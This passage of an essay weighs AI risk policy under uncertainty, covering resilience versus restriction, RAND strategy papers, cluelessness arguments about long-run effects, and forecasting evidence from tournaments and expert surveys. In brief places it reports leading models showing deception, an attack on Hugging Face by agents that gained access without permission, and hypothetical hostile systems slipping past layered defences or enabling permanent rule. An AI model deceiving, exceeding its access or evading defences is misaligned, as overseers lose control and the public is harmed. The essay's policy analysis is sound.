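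Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments using these risk estimates to restrict what people can do, because they think a liberal state shouldn't limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They don't object to researchers or companies using the estimates. They want governments to choose policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible.

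One reader of the essay replied that uncertainty also weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's own case. They had claimed that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and it's hard to see how they could know this if nobody can estimate the risk. The reader also asked why policies shouldn't have to help if the risk is high. These are good objections, because the argument about freedom explains why people who want restrictions should have to justify them, but it doesn't show that people would be safer without restrictions.

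### What they would pay for

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to reduce the uncertainty as well as cope with it. In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled the question. Narayanan and Kapoor think the risk of an AI system catastrophically defying its developers is similar, because the true risk may be zero and research could help show whether it is. They would fund studies of how criminals actually use AI, monitor AI's failures in use, and pay researchers with opposing views to work together. They would also judge every other AI policy partly by how much evidence it produces.

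For the uncertainty that remains, they recommend resilience. They borrow a definition from Marchant and Stevens, who describe it as the capacity of a system to deal with harm while protecting its core values and functions. Narayanan and Kapoor add that resilience should make harm less likely after a shock, such as the theft of a powerful model, as well as limit the damage if harm occurs. They divide the measures into four groups:

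- protecting the foundations of democracy, including the free press and fair labour markets
- building the ability to respond, through technical expertise in government, research on AI risks and openness from developers
- direct safeguards such as early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and defences against known dangers
- spreading AI more widely, through competition, openly released models and several regulators instead of one

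They call the first three groups "no regret" policies because they would help whatever happens to AI. Such policies can still leave regret as robust planners define it. In the invented scores, hospitals and power grids left regret when a domestic laboratory lost control of a system.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the fourth group could make a superintelligent system harder to control, but they recommend pursuing it cautiously and being ready to change course.

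### Why they think restrictions are brittle

Many people who fear a catastrophe want to limit who can obtain powerful AI, through export controls, licences or a ban on publishing model weights. Narayanan and Kapoor call this nonproliferation, after the policy for nuclear weapons. They expect it to become harder to enforce because the knowledge is already widespread and training is getting cheaper. If everyone relies on these restrictions, one leak or technical breakthrough could leave them with little protection.

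Restrictions can also leave many organisations dependent on the same few models. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to the early 2000s, when so many computers ran Microsoft Windows that malicious programs called worms could exploit the same flaws on all of them.

They would put most of the defences where an attacker has to act. For example, a model asked to write a persuasive email can't distinguish a salesman from a thief. But an email filter can look for suspicious patterns, and a browser can block the fake website the email links to. Someone trying to make a biological weapon still needs materials and equipment, so suppliers can screen orders whether or not the buyer had help from AI.

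This works only if defenders can keep up with attackers. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI tends to favour defenders in cybersecurity, because software makers can use it to find and fix flaws before anyone attacks. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* says it is hard to tell which side benefits more. The answer probably depends on the defender, since a large software company can fix a flaw much faster than a small hospital with old machines.

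### How the view changed in 2026

In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan restated their case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They were answering the writer Derek Thompson, who agreed that AI would affect jobs slowly but thought its dangers could justify stopping companies from selling some products.

Kapoor and Narayanan call an intervention extraordinary if it restricts people because of harms that haven't happened, burdens people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal democratic process. The more of these features it has, the more justification they want. They argue that inspectors could enforce nuclear nonproliferation, at great cost, because a bomb needs enriched uranium. AI has no equivalent physical bottleneck, and they think rival states can match the most advanced systems within months.

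Their main advice is the same, but they make some concessions. They accept that limiting access to advanced models might help in the short run, and that voluntary testing before release could give defenders time to prepare. They also say that the slow spread of AI through the economy offers little protection against misuse, because attackers don't have to wait for workplaces to reorganise. In another post that month in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues acknowledged growing evidence that AI agents can work on some tasks for very long periods with little or no human help.

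They think restrictions could provide a few extra months at most. That would help a hospital that needs two months to update its software, but would make little difference to one that needs ten years to build backup systems.

Kapoor and Narayanan blame the lack of progress on the number of people who have to cooperate. A president can restrict a few companies by invoking emergency powers, but resilience needs new laws, steady funding and agencies that work together. This explains why governments neglect resilience, but it's also a problem for the proposal, because a government that can't organise the work won't get the benefits.

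### Two RAND papers with different starting points

Researchers who don't share this picture of AI give similar advice. Brian Jackson's *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026) starts from national competition. It draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that accidents are inevitable in systems with many interacting parts and little slack, because nobody can foresee every combination of failures. Jackson expects AI agents to make such systems faster and less predictable, so he plans for a world of frequent AI accidents that fall short of a global catastrophe.

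He argues that the country that benefits most from AI may not be the first to build the most advanced systems, because accidents will offset part of the gains. In his example, a country that starts later but has 5 per cent lower costs from accidents eventually overtakes the country that was first.

The result depends heavily on how much countries lose to accidents. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI brings each country benefits of 100 a year, the winner loses 98 of that to accidents, and the runner-up starts ten years later but loses 5% less to accidents. The winner then gains 2 a year and the runner-up 6.9, so the runner-up takes the lead a little over four years after starting. If the winner lost only 10 a year to accidents, the runner-up would need 1,800 years. Resilience is therefore a strong competitive advantage only if AI accidents cause very large losses.

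Jackson has much more specific advice than Narayanan and Kapoor about who should do what:

- People who let an AI agent manage their money should keep a separate account that it can't reach.
- Companies should limit how fast agents can act, so that one mistake doesn't become thousands of orders for the same part.
- Infrastructure operators should keep manual or older systems they can return to, and data centres should be able to shut off one customer's system without shutting down everyone's.
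- Local officials should find out before an emergency whether they have the legal power to disconnect a data centre.
- National governments should support displaced workers, strengthen critical infrastructure and design liability and insurance rules that reward preparation.

He also points out that a company may not pay for protection if damage can still reach it through a careless neighbour. That gives the government a reason to coordinate or require some of this spending.

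In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) are more concerned that the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, could lead to war. If governments believe the first country to build AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage, they may take dangerous risks to win or to stop a rival.

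Frelinger and Mueller propose making the American AI industry and its supporting systems more resilient and developing ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons. They want the United States to avoid disaster whichever way the AI race goes and to keep its later options open. Their strategy isn't meant to win the race, and they don't want to slow AI down. They model it on the developments that made the Cold War nuclear rivalry more stable. However, according to a commentary listed in RAND's *Research and Commentary*, AGI won't allow as much time to adapt as nuclear weapons did.

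Because these writers agree, a minister can support backup systems without deciding whether AI is an ordinary technology or the centre of a new arms race. But they would spend any extra money differently. Jackson might spend it on a data centre's controls, Frelinger and Mueller on military defences, and Narayanan and Kapoor on reporting AI failures.

### A catastrophe with no recovery

Resilience is most valuable when people survive a shock, repair the damage and learn from it. A plan for restoring the power grid would be useless after a catastrophe that killed everyone, so only preventing such a catastrophe would help.

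Jackson leaves human extinction out of his scenarios, but he says this isn't a reason to ignore it and that his case for resilience isn't a case against prevention. Narayanan and Kapoor address the problem more directly. They think a system would have to behave well in minor jobs before anyone trusted it with important ones. For example, if a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws, its makers would shut it down and redesign it. They accept that leading models have shown some deception, but they see this as an engineering problem and note that developers can examine a model's internal workings. They also expect secure infrastructure and good cybersecurity to protect people from a disobedient system as well as from criminals.

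This reply is reasonable for systems that fail clumsily and early, but weaker for a system that can gain access without anyone's permission. Ravetz, Zumbrunn and Ramirez, in *Is AI becoming feral?*, discuss the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which hadn't earned their access by behaving well in minor jobs.

Several layers of defence can make a catastrophe much less likely without making it impossible. Suppose a hostile system has to get past three independent defences, each of which stops it 80 per cent of the time (an invented figure). It would get past all three in only 0.8 per cent of attempts. If the defences shared a weakness, perhaps because they all relied on the same AI model, that could rise to as much as 20 per cent. Even with independent defences, there is a 55 per cent chance that at least one of a hundred attempts would succeed. Defenders could then repair the weakness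 before the next attack only if the damage was recoverable.

Narayanan and Kapoor's last protection is to change course if the evidence changes. This is hard to reconcile with their support for open releases, because nobody can recall model weights once they are published. Ministers could adopt the first three groups of measures and still restrict the release of any model that might cause permanent harm.

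In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) models the race towards AGI as a game between competitors and finds that adding existential and systemic risks to the model could create conditions for cooperation on nonproliferation. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that governments could enforce an agreement for long. Even so, delaying a catastrophe that might be permanent could be valuable, especially if researchers used the time to make the technology safer.

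### Does resilience need scenarios?

A planner can prepare for some losses without knowing what will cause them. She could list what people need to survive, such as clean water, food, electricity and hospital care, and ask how long each could be interrupted before people died.

But people in the same town may disagree about what else to protect. Narayanan and Kapoor include the free press, which an emergency manager might leave out. Under Marchant and Stevens's definition, planners should preserve core values and functions, so someone still has to decide what those are.

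The cause also matters when people have to repair the damage. Jackson gives the example of a power cut that looks like the result of a thunderstorm but comes from a misbehaving AI system. Crews repair storm damage by clearing trees and replacing wires, but in this case officials might have to find the system, shut it down and correct the power company's records. They would not discover by counting generators that they lacked the authority or the skills to do this.

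People need some scenarios to find out what their plans depend on. In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe running an exercise called Robot Insurgency four times. Participants acted as senior US national security officials and had to recommend a response to an AI crisis. Ravetz and colleagues recommend rehearsing events outside the usual risk models, inviting critics to take part and choosing responses that people can monitor and reverse.

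A scenario doesn't have to be likely to be useful for planning. For example, a hospital might rehearse an improbable attack and discover that its backup radios depend on the same AI system as its telephones. It could then make the radios independent of that system, which would help in a flood even if the attack never came.

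## Doubts that effects a century away can guide a choice now

If a hospital makes its radios independent this year, its managers can find out fairly soon whether they work. The ministers also hope their programme will leave people better off in a hundred years, but nobody who signed it will be alive to check. Sceptics give three reasons not to base the decision on that hope. Planners may be unable to weigh the good distant effects against the bad ones, the good effects may not last, and the most important effects may be ones nobody has thought of. An action may be open to one of these objections but not another.

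### Good and bad effects that nobody can weigh

Almost anything a person does changes the distant future. In *Cluelessness*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves gives the example of helping an old lady across the road. The delay slightly changes when other people get home, and therefore which children they conceive. Those children go on to affect everyone they meet, and one result might be a murderous dictator in the twenty-second century.

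Greaves rejects some philosophers' hope that the distant effects of a choice die away or that the good and bad ones cancel out. The number of people affected is likely to grow with each generation, and a long series of random gains and losses tends to drift away from zero. If 10,000 independent effects are each equally likely to add or subtract one, the total's average distance from zero is about 80.

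But Greaves doesn't think this is a reason to walk past the old lady. For every story in which helping her leads to a dictator, there is an equally plausible one in which walking past does, so the two don't affect which action has the higher expected value.

The difficult cases are those Greaves calls complex cluelessness, in which people have some good reasons to expect an action's distant effects to be better than the alternative's, other good reasons to expect them to be worse, and no clear way to weigh the two. For example, a charity that gives out bed nets prevents children from dying of malaria, but this also affects the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that the world has too many people and that it has too few.

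AI safety research can create the same problem. Suppose a laboratory asks the ministers to fund work that would make AI systems follow instructions more reliably. People would be less likely to lose control of these systems, but customers would also find them more useful. That would attract investment and might bring much more powerful systems before anyone knew how to control them.

The ministers' advisers might agree that the work would directly cut the chance of a catastrophe by one percentage point but also bring powerful AI forward by a year. If they estimate that losing that year would add anywhere from 0.2 to 3 percentage points of risk, the overall effect could range from 0.8 points less risk to 2 points more. These figures are invented.

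Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, thinks it plausible that people with such ambiguous evidence should keep a whole set of probability estimates. He defends a rule for choosing between actions called maximality:

Prefer action a to action b only if EV(a, P) > EV(b, P) for every P in C

Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule judges each action by its lowest expected value across the estimates that the planner takes seriously. Mogensen considers this too pessimistic to be a requirement of rationality. Under maximality, the ministers would have no preference between funding the research and refusing, because the estimates differ on which has the higher expected value.

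The two options aren't tied. If they were, any small improvement to the research would make it the better choice. But if the laboratory improved the project enough to remove another 0.1 points of risk, the range would still run from 0.9 points less risk to 1.9 more, and the ministers still couldn't rank the options.

Mogensen applies the rule to a choice between the bed nets and the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which once let a boy recovering from leukaemia spend a day as Batman's sidekick. He concludes that someone who cares only about doing the most good need not prefer the bed nets, even though saving a child's life seems obviously better. Either donation might slightly change the chance of human extinction through its effects on population, technology or the environment, and even a minute change could outweigh all its other effects. He admits he can't prove the evidence is ambiguous enough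 to support this conclusion, and relies largely on intuition.

The ministers could instead settle on the most reasonable probabilities they can find and maximise expected value as usual. Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, points out that Greaves thinks this reply may turn out to be correct, while Mogensen calls it the "Naive Response". Greaves also observes that people face strong, conflicting reasons when they choose a job or decide whether to have children, yet most manage without much distress. So either people should be more troubled by those choices, or would-be donors should be less troubled about giving.

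Maximality also has the awkward consequence, which Mogensen acknowledges, that it allows you to turn down a certain gain. Suppose someone offers you two bets in a row on the same event. The first pays $15 if the event doesn't happen and costs you $10 if it does. The second pays $15 if the event happens and costs you $10 if it doesn't. If you accept both, you are certain to gain $5. But if you think the chance of the event could be anywhere from 10 to 90 per cent, the rule allows you to decline each bet in turn.

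Ministers could make a similar mistake by judging AI projects one at a time. They might do better to judge the research together with a limit on how quickly companies can deploy more powerful systems. The combination could reduce the risk under every estimate even if the research alone did not.

Planners can also look for work with fewer harmful side effects. Protecting a model's weights from theft and keeping manual controls in hospitals probably do little to make anyone's AI more capable. On a strict reading of Mogensen's argument, this doesn't help, because the patients a hospital saves also affect the population and the economy. But if planners ignore distant effects they have no specific reason to expect, the case for secure weights and hospital backups is much less doubtful than the case for research that also makes AI more useful.

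### Benefits that fade

Even a clearly good effect may not last. Suppose the ministers pass the law that lets inspectors shut a data centre, and each year there is a 2 per cent chance (an invented figure) that a later government will repeal it. This risk compounds, as a yearly risk of catastrophe does, so the law has about a 13 per cent chance (0.98¹⁰⁰) of still being in force after 100 years. If the law does the same amount of good in each year it is in force, its expected benefit in the hundredth year is about 13 per cent of a permanent law's.

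The ministers' influence also ends once a later government would have passed the law anyway. If the chance of that is 3 per cent each year, their influence shrinks by about 5 per cent a year in total, and only 0.6 per cent of it remains after a century.

The philosopher Christian Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, uses this kind of calculation to test longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should mainly determine what people do now. He compares two ways to spend $1 million. A public health programme would provide 10,000 extra years of healthy life. A project to reduce existential risk would slightly raise the chance that civilisation still exists in a thousand years, when Tarsney's "far future" begins. If people never settle other stars, the expected value of the second project is:

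EV = p × v × ∫₀ᵀ e⁻ʳᵗ dt

Here, p is the increase in the chance that civilisation survives the first thousand years, v is the value it produces each year after that, and T is the longest it could last. The rate r covers every later event that would make the project irrelevant. For example, another catastrophe might destroy the civilisation the project saved, or, if humanity had died out, another intelligent species might have evolved to take its place.

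Tarsney deliberately chooses figures unfavourable to the project. He assumes that if all of humanity worked on nothing else for a thousand years, it could raise its chance of survival by one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two-trillionths of that work, so p is 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. He also assumes that civilisation produces 6 billion years of healthy life annually for up to 500 million years. On these assumptions, the project does more good than the health programme only if r is below about one in 80 million a year.

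In another version of the model, people spread to other stars at a tenth of the speed of light, and each star supports 300 million people on average. The number of stars they can reach grows roughly with the cube of time, so a civilisation that lasts ten times as long is far more than ten times as valuable. The project is now worth more than the health programme if r is below about one in 7,400 a year. The table gives the project's value as a multiple of the health programme's.

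| Yearly rate of events that cancel the benefit (r) | People stay on Earth | People settle other stars |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.000012 | 0.00034 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0012 | 33,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.012 | 47 million |

Nobody knows which row is right, so Tarsney also assigns the favourable assumptions small probabilities. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that people will settle the stars and, if they do, a one-in-a-thousand chance that r is one in a million or lower. The project is then worth at least 47 times as much as the health programme. But almost all of that value comes from the one-in-a-million chance that both assumptions hold. Even then, the project has only a tiny chance of making any difference, so anyone who objects to fanaticism has reason to distrust the result.

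Less pessimistic figures strengthen the case. If the million dollars raises the chance of survival by one in ten billion, and a future civilisation produces 100 times as much value as today's without leaving the solar system, the project has the higher expected value whenever r is below about 0.6 per cent a year. Tarsney concludes that longtermism holds up well for people willing to act on minuscule probabilities, but that for everyone else it depends on facts about the future that nobody has established.

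### States that might last

Extinction is the clearest example of an effect that wouldn't fade, because no later government could undo it the way one could restore an inspectorate. Tarsney thinks the chance that another intelligent species or civilisation would replace humanity is at most one in a million each year. He therefore expects work against extinction to have longer-lasting effects than reforms to institutions or values, which people can more easily undo or achieve later.

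Survival is less likely to last than extinction, however. Tarsney cites the astronomer Martin Rees, who in 2003 gave humanity a 50 per cent chance of surviving the next century. If the risk stayed that high, humanity would have only about a one-in-a-thousand chance of surviving for a thousand years after an extinction was prevented. High future risk makes preventing one extinction less valuable in the very long run, unless people also find a way to reduce that risk.

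Lock-in is the other main candidate for a lasting effect. Tarsney describes institutions and values that could settle into any of several stable forms and then become very unlikely to change, so people who acted before then could have a lasting influence. AI might cause lock-in in politics. Dictators have often depended on soldiers and officials who could refuse an order, and their successors have sometimes dismantled what they built. A government whose police and army consisted of obedient AI systems might avoid both problems. If its chance of falling were one in 10,000 a year (an invented figure), it would have a 99 per cent chance of lasting a century.

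Nobody has observed a government with permanent power, and Tarsney warns that people may not understand societies well enough to tell which features are about to become permanent. The effect of preventing lock-in may also not last as long as lock-in would. If one ruler fails to seize permanent power this decade, another can try in the next. If the chance of someone succeeding were 2 per cent each year, only 13 per cent of the expected benefit would remain after a century. Each new government would therefore have to maintain the safeguards against lock-in.

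A temporary measure can still have a permanent effect. The inspectors' law might last only thirty years, but if the inspectors prevented an extinction in that time, it wouldn't matter much that a later government dismissed them. This doubt applies least to measures that prevent an irreversible event. It applies much more to a grant that gives one country a few years' lead in AI, because that country's rivals may catch up.

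### Outcomes missing from the list

Tarsney's calculations include only possibilities that someone has thought of. Mogensen and Thorstad, citing the philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson among others, note that people can also be unaware of some of the actions open to them. The ministers might overlook the best way to control AI as well as the worst thing it could do.

Anthony DiGiovanni (2026), in an essay also called *Cluelessness*, argues that unawareness undermines any attempt to rank actions by their total effects on everyone, everywhere and at all times. His argument has three steps:

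1. To prefer an action on these grounds, people need a reason to expect that they would judge its total consequences better if they could consider all of them.
2. They don't have such a reason if their picture of the consequences is too vague.
3. Their picture is too vague, because some outcomes are missing and the others are broad categories. "AI takes over", for example, covers many possible worlds that could differ enormously in value.

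He supports the last step partly by pointing to past discoveries that turned an apparently good idea into a bad one, or the reverse. For example, a funder might approve a safety project, reject it after learning that it could speed up AI, and approve it again after learning that it would mainly help the most careful developer. After two reversals, she has good reason to suspect that something she hasn't yet learned would reverse her decision again.

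DiGiovanni argues that not knowing whether the effects a planner has missed are good or bad doesn't make the two equally likely. The considerations people have found may also be a biased sample, perhaps because people pursue the ideas that interest them. In *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (2025), he proposes a form of expected value that allows for unawareness. It gives a range instead of a single number, and he thinks the ranges for different strategies are too wide to compare.

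Critics answer that people also overlook things when choosing between two builders, and nobody concludes from this that they can't choose. DiGiovanni thinks people can trust their judgement when they understand in detail how something works and have succeeded repeatedly in similar cases. Engineers installing a backup generator meet both conditions, but nobody meets either when predicting how a civilisation with superintelligent AI will develop over centuries.

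This distinction is sensible, and it still lets the ministers justify much of their programme. They can reasonably expect a generator to keep patients alive during a power cut, even though they can't claim to know how it will affect the total welfare of everyone who ever lives. DiGiovanni also limits his conclusion to impartial concern for everyone affected. He says people would still have other reasons to act, such as honesty and compassion. A government could add its duties to the people it serves.

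### Keeping options open and using simple rules

If later generations will know more about AI, ministers could aim to leave them good choices. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003) judged near-term actions partly in this way. For AI, this aim would favour keeping manual controls working, saving part of the budget, and refusing to publish model weights, which can't be withdrawn once released. Ministers could pursue it without predicting what people in 2126 will want to do.

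DiGiovanni mentions saving resources as a step people might justify without guessing at everything they are unaware of. But an open option is only useful if someone uses it well. A later government might waste the savings, or turn against its own citizens a system that the current government left in place. Opportunities also expire. If one country's AI-run government became permanent in the 2040s, money others had saved until 2060 might arrive too late to prevent it. Keeping options open is therefore a better argument against irreversible steps than for postponing everything.

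In another reply, Thorstad and Mogensen suggest that people who are clueless about long-term effects could use heuristics to compare actions. These are simple rules that don't require an estimate of expected value. One might be "Don't take a step that nobody can reverse." DiGiovanni objects that someone still has to explain why following such a rule would lead to better consequences.

Mogensen and Thorstad mention one possible explanation, though they aren't sure they accept it. A plan that does well in all the scenarios people can imagine may also be more likely to avoid catastrophe in the ones they can't. This seems plausible when an unknown danger does familiar damage, such as cutting off the power, but much less plausible when the damage is unlike anything people have imagined. People won't be able to settle the matter from experience soon, since Tarsney knows of no collection of forecasts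 for more than a century ahead that would show how accurate such forecasts are.

### Reasons that don't depend on the next century

The ministers can avoid much of this argument by asking what their programme would do for people alive now. Suppose the hospital backups cost £2 billion and would prevent £3 billion of harm from storms, faults and cyberattacks over twenty years (invented figures). They would be worth buying even if nobody could predict anything about 2126. A large safety budget might pass the same test, since Jones found that a 1 per cent risk of extinction could justify one without counting anyone not yet born. Tarsney's model omits these benefits because it excludes anything the risk-reduction project achieves in its first thousand years.

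DiGiovanni questions whether people who set aside the effects they are clueless about can still claim to be impartial. If they can, he says, they should arguably prioritize causes with near-term benefits. Someone who cares equally about all generations may object that this ignores most of the people affected. But caring about people in 2126 doesn't help the ministers choose unless someone can tell which choice would be better for those people.

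Ministers who cared only about the present generation could still be clueless about the effects of some projects. The research on reliable AI, for example, might speed up dangerous systems within ten years. But the ministers would have a better chance of finding out whether it did over this shorter horizon. They could check whether the companies building the most powerful systems were using the results to make those systems more capable, and stop the funding if they were.

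## How much can be known about a hazard that has not happened

A government that funds safety research has a fair chance of finding out within a few years whether companies are using the results to build more dangerous systems, but it can't check a claim that AI has a 3 per cent chance of causing human extinction by 2100. Carlsmith thinks people can usefully estimate such a risk by breaking it into steps, while Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody has justified any estimate of it.

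An inexact estimate may be good enough for some decisions and not for others. If an adviser overstated every AI hazard tenfold, ministers could still use her figures to decide which AI hazard to tackle first. But they would need more accurate figures to decide how to divide spending between AI and pandemics.

### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 participants, who were either superforecasters or specialists in particular risks. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how they answered 59 questions about long-run dangers. They first made forecasts alone, then discussed them online in separate groups of superforecasters and specialists. The organisers then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of specialists, and the merged groups debated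 the questions and submitted new forecasts. The organisers offered prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030.

Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, reports that the superforecasters' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38 per cent, while the specialists' was 3 per cent. It also reports that the two groups' estimates barely moved closer together during the debate.

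The disagreement between superforecasters and specialists is a reason to doubt both groups' figures. People who share evidence and reason well should usually end up closer together, unless they started with very different assumptions. With no record of AI catastrophes to draw on, a superforecaster might start from how rarely predicted disasters happen, and a specialist from what a superintelligent system could do.

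The gap also matters for policy. Spread evenly from 2022 to 2100, the specialists' estimate is about 0.4 per cent a decade and the superforecasters' is about 0.05 per cent. Under Jones's main assumptions about everything else, the best safety budget is zero when the risk over about ten years is 0.1 per cent, which lies between the two estimates.

Waiting until 2100 would do little to show which figure is right, for the same reason that a quiet decade wouldn't. Someone who started with equal confidence in each figure and saw humanity survive the century should end up only 50.7 per cent confident in the superforecasters' figure.

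### Checking the shorter forecasts

In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the Forecasting Research Institute scored 38 of the tournament's other, shorter-term questions, whose answers were known by mid-2025. Superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate overall, so the ministers can't settle the disagreement by trusting whichever group has the better record.

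The results for AI were less even. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the institute's summary, says that participants underestimated AI progress, superforecasters most of all. Language models scored much higher than expected on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, which test competition mathematics, academic knowledge and reading comprehension. According to Longterm Wiki, the specialists had given the progress that occurred an average probability of 24.6 per cent, and the superforecasters 9.7 per cent.

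These results probably have a common cause, because improvements in language models tend to raise scores on many tests at once. If the ministers therefore count the results as a single event, that event was about 2.5 times as likely on the specialists' figures as on the superforecasters'. Someone who began undecided about which group to trust on AI progress should now be about 72 per cent confident in the specialists. The ministers can learn more from this surprise than from surviving until 2100.

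Test scores can show forecasters that AI is progressing faster than they expected, but they don't directly measure the risk of catastrophe. A superforecaster who gave a low estimate of that risk because she expected slow progress might raise it, since dangerous systems could arrive sooner. But she might have had a different reason for her low estimate. The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's argument, for example, expected people to build powerful systems but doubted that the systems would permanently take power from humanity. Faster progress on mathematics problems gives them little reason to drop that doubt.

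### Forecasts over decades

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected political experts' forecasts for about two decades. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that the experts rarely beat simple rules, such as assuming that recent trends would continue. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2023), which he wrote with three colleagues, examined forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead. It reported that specialists did better than generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders.

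Some people can therefore make useful forecasts about some subjects decades ahead, but the study deliberately concentrated on subjects that change slowly and rarely. A forecaster in 1988 could count how many countries had acquired nuclear weapons since 1945 and expect roughly the same pace to continue. Someone forecasting AI catastrophes has no similar record to count from, and AI changes much faster than borders do.

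It is also hard to know in advance where expertise will help. Specialists had an advantage on nuclear weapons but not on borders, though someone might reasonably have expected one there too. The ministers can't tell from these studies whether AI specialists are more like the experts on nuclear weapons or the experts on borders.

### A survey of 272 specialists

The tournament's participants made their forecasts before many recent advances. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) provides newer and more detailed judgements. It surveyed 272 AI specialists from 37 countries between September and November 2025. The survey used three rounds of the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own.

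The specialists considered 24 kinds of AI risk, but estimated harm only in areas they knew about. For each risk they assessed, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm that might occur in the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to things such as democracy and privacy. They did this once assuming that companies and governments took no additional measures against AI risks, and once assuming "pragmatic" and cost-effective measures.

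In the first future, the average chance of catastrophe was at least 10 per cent for 18 of the 24 risks. With the extra measures, it remained above 10 per cent for five risks and above 5 per cent for all of them. The table gives the results for the five risks that the specialists rated most severe overall.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, no extra measures | With pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
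| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |
| False or misleading information | 12.8% | between 5 and 10% |

These figures are much higher than the tournament's, but a catastrophe in this survey could be much smaller. The damage from Hurricane Katrina, for example, would have qualified. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent, but one of those tournaments counted only events that killed at least 800 million people. The definitions must explain some of the difference, but nobody can say how much because the specialists didn't give separate probabilities for deaths and financial losses.

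The survey also doesn't give a total risk. Suppose that 18 catastrophes each had a 10 per cent chance of happening. The chance of at least one would be 85 per cent if they were independent, but only 10 per cent if they always happened together. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask whether the risks were connected, but think they probably are.

The survey presents its results as expert beliefs rather than tested probabilities. The 95 per cent confidence interval for dangerous capabilities, 16.9 to 26.4 per cent, reflects only how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts. If most people in the field shared the same mistake, a larger survey would produce a narrower interval around the wrong answer.

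Such a mistake could easily arise from who takes part. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may worry about it more than their peers do, and Saeri and colleagues add that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do. Another survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), found that the AI experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about a catastrophe. This could mean that learning about the subject gives people good reasons to worry, or that worried people are more likely to study it. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations, which have opposite implications for whether the ministers should listen most to safety specialists.

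The specialists' estimates are probably most reliable for harms that have already caused losses they could count. Saeri and colleagues raised their financial threshold from $10 billion to $100 billion after a pilot test, because some of the harms already cost more than $10 billion a year. They name cybercrime as an area with useful precedents. They found more disagreement about dangerous capabilities and the concentration of power, which have no comparable history and are near the top of the table.

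The ministers also need to know how much a particular programme would reduce the risk. The extra "pragmatic" measures nearly halved the average estimate for dangerous capabilities, but Saeri and colleagues did not define these measures and acknowledge that each expert may have imagined a different set. The ministers therefore can't use these figures to decide between inspectors and hospitals.

### Models built from smaller parts

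Modellers try to avoid asking anyone to guess the chance of a whole catastrophe. The Reactor Safety Study used diagrams called fault trees, which trace backwards from an accident, and event trees, which trace forwards from a first failure and branch wherever a safety system could work or fail.

Suppose criminals use AI to attack power companies 40 times a year. They get into the company's network in 25 per cent of attempts, reach the control systems in 10 per cent of those cases, and cause a blackout that lasts more than a day in 5 per cent of those. The tree predicts 0.05 long blackouts a year, or one every 20 years. These figures are invented, and analysts would struggle to replace them with real ones.

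Jackson and colleagues describe three sources of data, each with serious gaps. Tests can show that an AI system has a capability, but not how often people will use it to cause harm. Incident reports often leave out which tools the attackers used, and companies may be more willing to publish their successes than their failures. Researchers also need to compare attacks that use AI with attacks that don't, but this will get harder as criminals come to use AI routinely.

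Modellers therefore ask experts for the missing figures. Jackson and colleagues warn that experts also struggle to give informed answers without data. A detailed diagram may contain the same guesses as a survey, in a form that looks more like engineering. Some modellers now ask language models to stand in for the experts, which is cheaper but relies on AI systems to estimate how dangerous AI systems are.

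Another difficulty is that the steps are rarely independent. Suppose an attack has three steps, and AI is equally likely to turn out bad at helping with all of them or good at helping with all of them. Each step has a 10 per cent chance of success in the first case and a 50 per cent chance in the second (these figures are also invented). The average chance at each step is 30 per cent, so an analyst who multiplied the averages would estimate a 2.7 per cent chance that the attack succeeds. The correct figure is 6.3 per cent, because an AI system that makes one step easier also makes the others easier.

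According to Jackson and colleagues, most current models treat their inputs as independent. A modeller could add connections between them, but ten inputs have 45 possible pairs, and she would need evidence about each. Adding the connections might make the diagram more realistic but the figures less reliable.

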